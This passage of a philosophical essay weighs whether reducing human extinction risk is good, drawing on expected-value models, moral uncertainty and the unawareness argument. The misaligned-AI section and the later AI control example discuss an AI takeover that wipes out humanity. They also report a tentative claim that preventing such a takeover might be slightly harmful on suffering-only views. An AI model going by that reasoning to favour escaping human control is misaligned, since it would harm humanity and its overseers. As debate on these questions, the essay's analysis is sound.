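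DiGiovanni's main worry is that humans will spread wildlife, or simulations of it, beyond Earth. He supposes a 0.0001% chance that they fill a million Earth-sized planets with wildlife, or use an equivalent amount of energy on simulations. The expected increase is 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 Earth's worth of wildlife.

Suppose wild animals on Earth would experience one unit of future suffering without humans. If surviving humans eliminate all of it, the expected total with humans is 0 + 1 = 1, the same as with extinction. If they eliminate only half, the total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and extinction looks better. DiGiovanni's claim that survival means more expected suffering therefore holds unless humans eliminate all wild animal suffering on Earth, in which case his figures give equal totals.

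If the chance were ten times smaller, survival would be better as long as humans eliminated more than a tenth of the suffering on Earth. If there were a billion planets instead of a million, the additional suffering would equal that of a thousand Earths. DiGiovanni calls his figures conservative and notes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has around ten trillion stars. But nobody knows the probability to within several orders of magnitude, and the same method can favour survival. With a one in a million chance that humans relieve the suffering on a million inhabited planets, the expected relief also equals the suffering on one Earth. We know humans could spread Earth's wildlife, but we don't know whether there is any elsewhere for them to help.

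### Other colonisers

The wildlife calculation also assumes that nobody else colonises space after humans die out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other colonisers to be worse than humans by our standards, because our reflected preferences depend partly on human culture and brains.

DiGiovanni turns this into a condition for people who think that human colonisation would be bad. Call the value of human colonisation −*D*. If humans die out, others colonise with probability *p* and are *x* times as bad, so extinction has an expected value of −*pxD*. Preventing extinction therefore changes the expected value by

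−*D* + *pxD* = *D*(*px* − 1).

This is positive only if *x* > 1/*p*. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that *p* is 30%, so the others would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad as humans. The threshold is somewhat higher than that, because DiGiovanni measures *x* per unit of space and time. Another species on Earth might need millions of years to catch up with us, and extraterrestrials might need billions, so they would reach less of the universe. If they could settle only half as much, *x* would have to exceed 6.7.

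A footnote to the 2018 essay contains a model that helps show what this requires. Let *v* be the ratio of value to disvalue under human colonisation. For the others, that ratio is *r* times as high, and the total amount of value and disvalue is *a* times as large, with *r* and *a* both between 0 and 1. Someone who counts only disvalue then gets

*x* = *a*(1 + *v*)/(1 + *rv*).

Neither essay uses the model to find *x*, and the inputs below are invented. One input is *v* = 10, which means that human colonisation would create ten times as much value as disvalue.

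| Total value and disvalue compared with humans (*a*) | *x* if *r* = 0.5 | *x* if *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1) | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Half (0.5) | 0.9 | 2.8 |

*x* exceeds 3.3 in only one of the four cases. For it to exceed 3.3, *r* would have to be below 0.23 if the other colonisers created as much value and disvalue in total as humans, and below 0.065 if they created half as much. If human colonisation would create only as much value as disvalue, *x* could never exceed 2. So the argument is strongest for someone who expects a mostly happy human future but still thinks it would be bad because of the suffering in it.

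The evidence about *x* is thin, because we know of only one species that might colonise space. Humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes and partly to other animals, but they have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown more planned aggression than other primates. DiGiovanni expects other evolved species to care roughly as much as we do about spreading life, and perhaps about reducing suffering too. One reader suggested that civilisations that simply want as much life as possible would settle more of space than compassionate ones. DiGiovanni found this reasonable but replied that evolution may not produce creatures with a direct desire for more life. He concludes that the evidence doesn't robustly support *x* > 1/*p*, and notes that Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't claim that it does.

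Estimates of *p* also vary widely. It could be very low if Earth-like planets with complex life are extremely rare, but some models of alien expansion make it high. *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis* (Riché 2025) examines the possibility that other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources humanity could have used, and would do about as much good with them. If *p* and *x* are both close to 1, *px* − 1 is close to zero, and human survival makes little difference to the long-run total on either a pessimistic or an optimistic view.

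### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI could start colonising space soon after wiping out humanity. If it were certain to do so, *p* would be 1, and a pessimist would have reason to prevent the takeover whenever the AI would be even slightly worse than humans.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think an AI takeover would make the future worse on nearly all moral views. An AI whose goals are unrelated to ours might create vast numbers of digital minds as tools, without concern for their welfare. DiGiovanni suggests, very tentatively, that misaligned AIs would cause slightly less suffering than humans. That would put *x* just below 1, and on a view that counts only suffering, preventing an AI takeover would be slightly harmful. A classical utilitarian could accept DiGiovanni's forecast and still want to prevent the takeover, because the AI would probably also create much less happiness.

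DiGiovanni gives no argument of his own here and refers readers to *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. Tomasik leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering in expectation.

St. Jules (2021) asked online whether work on AI safety might make some s-risks more likely, and the discussion that followed helps explain why the answer is unclear. An AI with no interest in consciousness might create very little suffering, but one with *nearly* human values could be much worse, because it would have a concept of suffering and an error might turn "minimise" into "maximise". steve2152 compared AI design to throwing darts at a board where the bullseye is an excellent future, some other parts are terrible, and missing the board scores zero. Better aim is then dangerous if it turns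 complete misses into hits on the terrible parts. He expects developers to hit the board anyway, since everyone wants AI to do roughly what they ask, so he thinks safety work reduces s-risks overall. St. Jules wasn't convinced, because an AI closer to human values might create more sentient beings and come into more conflict with other agents.

### Relieving suffering that already exists

Human survival could also reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that we may live in a simulation and be able to affect what lies outside it, and that fundamental physics may matter morally. They expect most of the value to come from things nobody has thought of yet.

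"The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive" illustrates the argument with an estimate made of "wild guesses". The estimate assumes a 20% chance that the universe already contains things we would care about on reflection, in which case altruistic agents would spend 25% of their resources on reducing existing disvalue. It also assumes that altruistic effort is 40 times as large as anti-altruistic effort, which aims at what we disvalue, and that creating disvalue takes as many resources as relieving it.

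Anti-altruistic effort is then about 1/40 of the total, or 2.5%. The effort that relieves existing disvalue is 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 5%. Humanity would therefore relieve about twice as much disvalue as it created. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this an upper bound, since there may not be enough disvalue in the universe for that much effort to relieve.

DiGiovanni accepts every input except the 40 to 1 ratio, and he thinks 10 to 1 is the highest justifiable figure. Agents who spread successfully will probably want more life and may cause more suffering as a by-product, even when they mean to help.

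| Altruistic to anti-altruistic effort | Disvalue relieved | Disvalue created |
|---|---|---|
| 40:1 | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 21:1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 10:1 | 4.5% | 10% |

The two essays' ratios fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, which is about 21 to 1. Neither ratio comes from data. The other guesses matter just as much. Even at 10 to 1, humanity would relieve slightly more disvalue than it created if the chance that the universe contains things we care about were 45% instead of 20%.

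The estimate also counts only disvalue that agents create on purpose, so it omits the careless harm that worries DiGiovanni most. Suppose agents spend ten times as much on their other goals as on altruistic and anti-altruistic effort combined. If each unit of that spending caused 1/400 as much disvalue as a unit of deliberate harm, it would add another 2.5%, enough to eliminate the advantage at 40 to 1.

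## From a doubtful sign to a choice of priorities

Whether human survival looks good depends partly on how much weight we give to suffering. Most people aren't certain how much weight to give it, but they still have to decide what to work on.

### Moral uncertainty

One popular rule for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's expected choiceworthiness is the sum, across moral theories, of how strongly each theory favours the action multiplied by your credence (degree of confidence) in that theory.

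Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord applied this rule to population ethics in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). On the total view, the value of settling space grows without limit as the number of settlements, *n*, increases. Several rival views oppose settlement, but only up to a fixed limit. So if *n* is large enough, the rule favours settlement even for someone with very little credence in the total view. In an invented example, someone has 1% credence in the total view, which values each settlement at +1, and 99% in rivals whose objection never exceeds 1,000. Settlement comes out ahead once 0.01*n* exceeds 990, or *n* exceeds 99,000.

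DiGiovanni replies that this doesn't support the *symmetric* total view in particular. Suffering-focused total views also add up value across everyone, so the strength of their objection also grows without limit as settlements are added. Suppose someone has 60% credence in the symmetric view, at +1 per settlement, and 10% in a suffering-focused one, at −10. Ignoring their other views, the sum for *n* settlements is 0.6*n* − *n* = −0.4*n*. If the suffering-focused figure is −5 instead, the sum is +0.1*n*. The sign now depends on the credences and the exchange rate between the theories, not on the number of settlements. Nobody knows how to set that rate when one theory includes lexical priority and the other doesn't.

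On some intermediate views, extra happy lives add less and less value, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. If the value of happy lives can never exceed 1,000 units and each settlement adds 0.01 units of suffering, the total must be negative beyond 100,000 settlements. Someone with this view could think it good that people live on Earth but bad if they settled the galaxy.

DiGiovanni admits that the rule shouldn't let a tiny credence settle everything. Most consequentialists wouldn't let a tiny credence in absolute moral prohibitions determine all their choices, and he thinks the same restraint should apply to extreme suffering. This is fair, but it means he can conclude only that moral uncertainty doesn't clearly favour preventing extinction. The same restraint also weakens any argument that relies on a small credence in the total view and enormous stakes.

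Giving some weight to other moral theories should move people in different directions depending on where they start. Someone who has acted only on a suffering-focused theory should become more favorable to work to reduce extinction risk, while a convinced symmetric utilitarian should become less favorable to it. DiGiovanni thinks most effective altruists are closer to the utilitarian. He also cites William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, who observe that no reasonable moral view makes relieving suffering less important than promoting happiness. Averaging across views therefore gives suffering at least a little extra weight. DiGiovanni's argument needs more than a little, since he concedes that extinction work is probably good on many views that weight suffering only slightly more.

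Ord has argued, on non-consequentialist grounds, that each generation inherits a legacy and would betray its predecessors by letting it end. DiGiovanni doubts that every implicit contract between generations binds us, and suggests that we may owe more to the victims of our ancestors' atrocities. He finds virtue ethics also inconclusive, because protecting humanity could be prudent and loving, or callous towards those who will suffer.

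### Lesser catastrophes and coordination

In practice, projects that reduce extinction risk also affect the risk of catastrophes that people survive. A pandemic or nuclear war that could kill everyone is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz worry about what the survivors would do next. Competition for scarce resources might lead states to race carelessly to build powerful AI. Values might also get worse. The present period of social progress is historically unusual, and we don't understand its causes well enough to expect it to resume after a collapse.

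"The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive" estimates very roughly that preventing catastrophes short of extinction has about 50% as much long-term impact as preventing extinction. To use invented numbers, this would be true if such a catastrophe were ten times as likely as extinction and did a twentieth as much long-term damage.

The benefit may not be enough for a pessimist. If survival is worth −100 to them and preventing the lesser catastrophes is worth +50, the project is still worth −50. DiGiovanni adds that a catastrophe might slightly reduce the chance that humanity ever colonises space, which a pessimist would see as a benefit. Even so, he thinks preventing the catastrophes most likely to wreck global cooperation is potentially promising.

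DiGiovanni's main objection concerns which risks longtermists choose to work on. Because pandemics and nuclear wars rarely kill *everyone*, many longtermists conclude that they should work on something more likely to do so, usually AI. They can't then also claim credit for preventing the lesser catastrophes. DiGiovanni points out that AI alignment appears to be the leading cause within extinction work, and the catastrophe argument doesn't cover it.

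DiGiovanni similarly argues that if international cooperation lowers extinction risk, people who mainly want cooperation should promote it directly. Work on s-risks also tends to promote cooperation, so this benefit isn't a reason to prefer extinction work to the alternatives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz come close to this view. They expect targeted extinction projects to have smaller and less certain effects on peace and stability than broad efforts do, and think broad efforts may be among the most promising ways to improve the future.

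An older Center on Long-Term Risk essay, *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, reached much the same conclusion, ranking averting catastrophes below directly promoting compromise over advanced AI. In a July 2015 note, its author withdrew support for work on non-AI extinction risks because some of them, such as malicious biotechnology, seemed too likely to cause extinction rather than just mayhem and conflict. That likelihood makes preventing them less attractive to someone who thinks survival is bad.

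People who don't share this pessimism have also questioned whether extinction deserves special priority. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving found no clear case for focusing only on outright extinction from pandemics or nuclear weapons and not on lesser catastrophes, and thought AI was the most debatable exception. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, Alexandrie and Eden examine the argument, which they trace to Derek Parfit, that extinction deserves this priority when future people count equally. They conclude that existential risk mitigation is not uniquely cost-effective under standard population models.

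### Whether other work does more good

DiGiovanni points out that even if preventing extinction is good in expectation, reducing s-risks or improving humanity's long-run course (trajectory change) may be better.

Doubt about whether reducing extinction risk is good makes it more likely that improving the future should take priority. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that survival leads either to a good future worth +120 or to a bad one worth −100. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of the average value of a future in which humanity survives. Making the good future one percentage point more likely, given survival, is worth 0.9 × 0.01 × 220 = 1.98.

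| Chance that a surviving humanity has a good future | Average future | One point less extinction risk | One point better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +76 | +0.76 | +1.98 |
| 50% | +10 | +0.10 | +1.98 |
| 30% | −34 | −0.34 | +1.98 |

The optimist in the top row should still choose extinction work if reducing extinction risk by a point takes less than about two fifths of the resources needed to improve the trajectory by a point. At even odds, the threshold falls to about a twentieth. In the bottom row, extinction work is not the better choice, however few resources it takes.

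Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that extinction risk is the easier target because we know of specific risks this century, we have reasonable ideas for reducing them, and averting an extinction event would have effects for millions of years. Someone who tries to improve today's values has to hope that later generations will keep the improvement. This is the best argument against DiGiovanni's ranking, and he doesn't estimate how much s-risk work achieves for a given effort. He concedes in a footnote that doubts about how easily anyone can produce value make other longtermist work look less promising too. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't know how large the difference in tractability is either, and they allow that someone may yet find equally effective ways to improve the future.

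In practice, the two sides are closer than the titles of their essays suggest. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want longtermists as a group to fund extinction risk reduction alongside efforts such as extending moral concern to more beings and "worst-case" AI safety research. They expect people with very disvalue-focused views to prefer work that doesn't aim mainly at reducing extinction risk. In the comments on the 2018 essay, one of them agreed that uncertainty about the welfare of digital minds gives "some reason to deprioritize extinction risk reduction", but stressed that the value of such work also depends on what would happen without humans and on the effects of lesser catastrophes.

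In 2022 Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, a group formed to criticise the 2018 thesis, published *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*. They set out the main uncertainties and the reasons why work to reduce extinction risk could have negative expected value, and recommended DiGiovanni's critique as background reading. So the critique had become part of the literature on the question, but this is not evidence that it changed anyone's priorities.

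### The unawareness argument

DiGiovanni has since developed a much broader objection that also applies to his own recommendations. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen had already argued, in *Maximal Cluelessness*, that many of effective altruism's priority rankings conflict with a seemingly reasonable rule for deciding under deep uncertainty. DiGiovanni's version starts from *unawareness*, meaning that we picture many possible consequences of our actions only crudely and have never thought of others.

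DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises:

- *Normative:* To prefer action A to action B on impartial altruistic grounds, we need to "expect" that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in A's favour isn't enough.
- *Conceptual:* If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no grounds for expecting A's value to be higher than B's, lower or equal.
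- *Empirical:* Our understanding is in fact that coarse for any pair of actions.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. This is different from judging all actions equally good. A small bonus to one of two equally good actions would make it the better one, but if the two can't be compared, the same bonus may leave them incomparable.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives a formal version. It uses a set of probability distributions over possible futures, instead of just one, when our evidence gives us no reason to prefer any of them over the others. Under what philosophers call the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

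His worked example is AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. He guesses that such work changes the chance of a permanent rogue AI takeover by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Control work might make a takeover more likely if, for instance, AI companies become complacent. He says he pulled the numbers "out of thin air", and he argues that nobody can justify a narrower range.

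He distinguishes two ways an intervention can fail. It lacks *outcome robustness* if we can't tell whether the result it aims for is good. It lacks *implementation robustness* if we can't tell whether it would bring about that result without doing greater harm elsewhere. The distinction helps show how far he has moved since 2021. His critique of extinction work was mostly about outcome robustness, because it concerned whether human survival is good. Work on s-risks has strong outcome robustness, since almost everyone agrees that less astronomical suffering is better, but its implementation robustness is much weaker.

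A simple comparison, with invented numbers, shows the problem:

| Work | Effect on probability | Value of the outcome | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction | Survival 1 point more likely | −50 to +100 | −0.5 to +1 |
| Reducing s-risks | S-risk between 0.2 points less likely and 0.1 points more likely | −1,000 | −1 to +2 |

If the two uncertainties are independent, extinction work could be better than s-risk work by up to 2 or worse by up to 2.5. Under the maximality rule, neither is better than the other, and neither is better than doing nothing.

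Work to reduce extinction risk can have implementation problems too. A commenter on the 2018 essay gave the example of publicising research on spraying aerosols into the stratosphere, which might lead to a treaty or might alert governments to a dangerous technology they hadn't considered.

One of DiGiovanni's own examples is especially awkward for work on s-risks. In his 2021 essay, he feared that people would treat digital minds as badly as farmed animals. Campaigning for digital minds' welfare is an obvious response, but he now notes that it could help misaligned AIs take over by winning them human sympathy, and he can't tell whether the benefits outweigh that risk.

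None of this retracts the 2021 essay. DiGiovanni doesn't discuss s-risk work by name in the restatement, and he doesn't discuss the essay at all in *AMA*, a 2026 question-and-answer thread about the unawareness argument. But he wrote in a comment under the restatement that we are probably clueless about "the comparison of any two actions", which would include comparing s-risk work with extinction work. His preference for reducing s-risks would then need some other justification. He allows for one, since values such as honesty and compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences.

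The empirical premise rests partly on past surprises. People who care about animals once had good reason to think eating less beef was clearly beneficial, until they considered that diners might switch to chicken, which harms many more animals. In *AMA*, a reader objected that effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of ideas they already had in 2016. DiGiovanni replied that knowing about a danger only vaguely is also a form of unawareness, because people may give it too little weight until they see exactly how it could happen.

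### Replies to the unawareness argument

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way the unknown consequences point doesn't justify assuming they cancel out exactly. Each new discovery should also change what we expect from the consequences we haven't discovered, though it is unclear by how much.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions involve unawareness too, and we aren't clueless about those. DiGiovanni thinks the difference is one of degree. No reasonable way of filling in the unknowns makes an ordinary sandwich likely to kill you, whereas the total value of an action across the cosmos can change sign with small, arbitrary choices about how to fill them in. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler asks where to draw the line between the two kinds of case. He argues that an impartial altruist can justify a choice in at least some contrived situations.

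The EA Forum held its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* from 17 to 23 August 2026, alongside an essay competition that drew 76 entries. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the judges withheld the special prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, with Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, so the decision was not independent of him.

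Elliott Thornley won first place with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He accepts the framework of many probability distributions but argues that some actions are still ruled out under it. Suppose the evidence allows any probability between 10% and 90% for some claim. One bet pays 100 if the claim is true, another pays 100 if it is false, and a safe option pays 40. Neither bet has a higher expected value than the safe option across the whole range of probabilities. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets has an expected value of 50 whatever the probability, so taking the safe 40 is a mistake.

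Such mistakes are harder to find in real life. Thornley proposed comparing an action with its near neighbours, such as a $5.00 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01, and ruling it out if it could never be better than both. A commenter showed that this doesn't work, and Thornley agreed. In the example above, a safe option paying 50 would never be the single best choice, but no coin toss would beat it.

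Clifton's reservation matters more here. Aldred and Tremlett report that he thinks being the best action under *one* admissible distribution is very weak support, since the same action may look terrible under another. Extinction work and s-risk work could both pass this test. To choose among the actions that pass, Thornley would use the probabilities he would give if forced to name a number, so the ordinary forecasts would matter again.

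Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, criticizes the maximality rule in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. If 999 admissible distributions strongly favour A and one slightly favours B, the rule gives no ranking, even though excluding that one distribution would make A clearly better. Vinding prefers to measure how far the evidence favours an action. One formula he considers divides the gap between the midpoints of the two actions' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If A's expected value lies between −10 and 90 and B's between −20 and 20, the midpoints are 40 and 0, and A is ahead by 40 ÷ (50 + 20), or about 0.57.

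This seems closer to how people weigh conflicting evidence, but the formula has the odd consequence that adding the same background event to both actions can reverse their ranking. Vinding doesn't think this is necessarily a defect, and he isn't committed to the formula. DiGiovanni's objection would also apply to other graded measures. He sees no reason to think the best case for an action is further from zero than the worst case, so he can't say where the midpoint lies. Vinding replies that the arguments for the best strategies, such as building the capacity to act on later discoveries, are stronger than the arguments against them.

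The other second-place essay, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, defends a form of *bracketing*, which means basing decisions on the consequences we aren't clueless about. Its version prefers an action if it is better for some individual and we can't say that it is worse for anybody. DiGiovanni thinks that bracketing would arguably favour helping people in the near term over both extinction work and s-risk work. But he doubts that it would give much guidance even on how to help people in the near term. In his comments on the essay, which Aldred and Tremlett published with the results, he notes that a donation to prevent malaria also seems to benefit some people in the far future and harm others.
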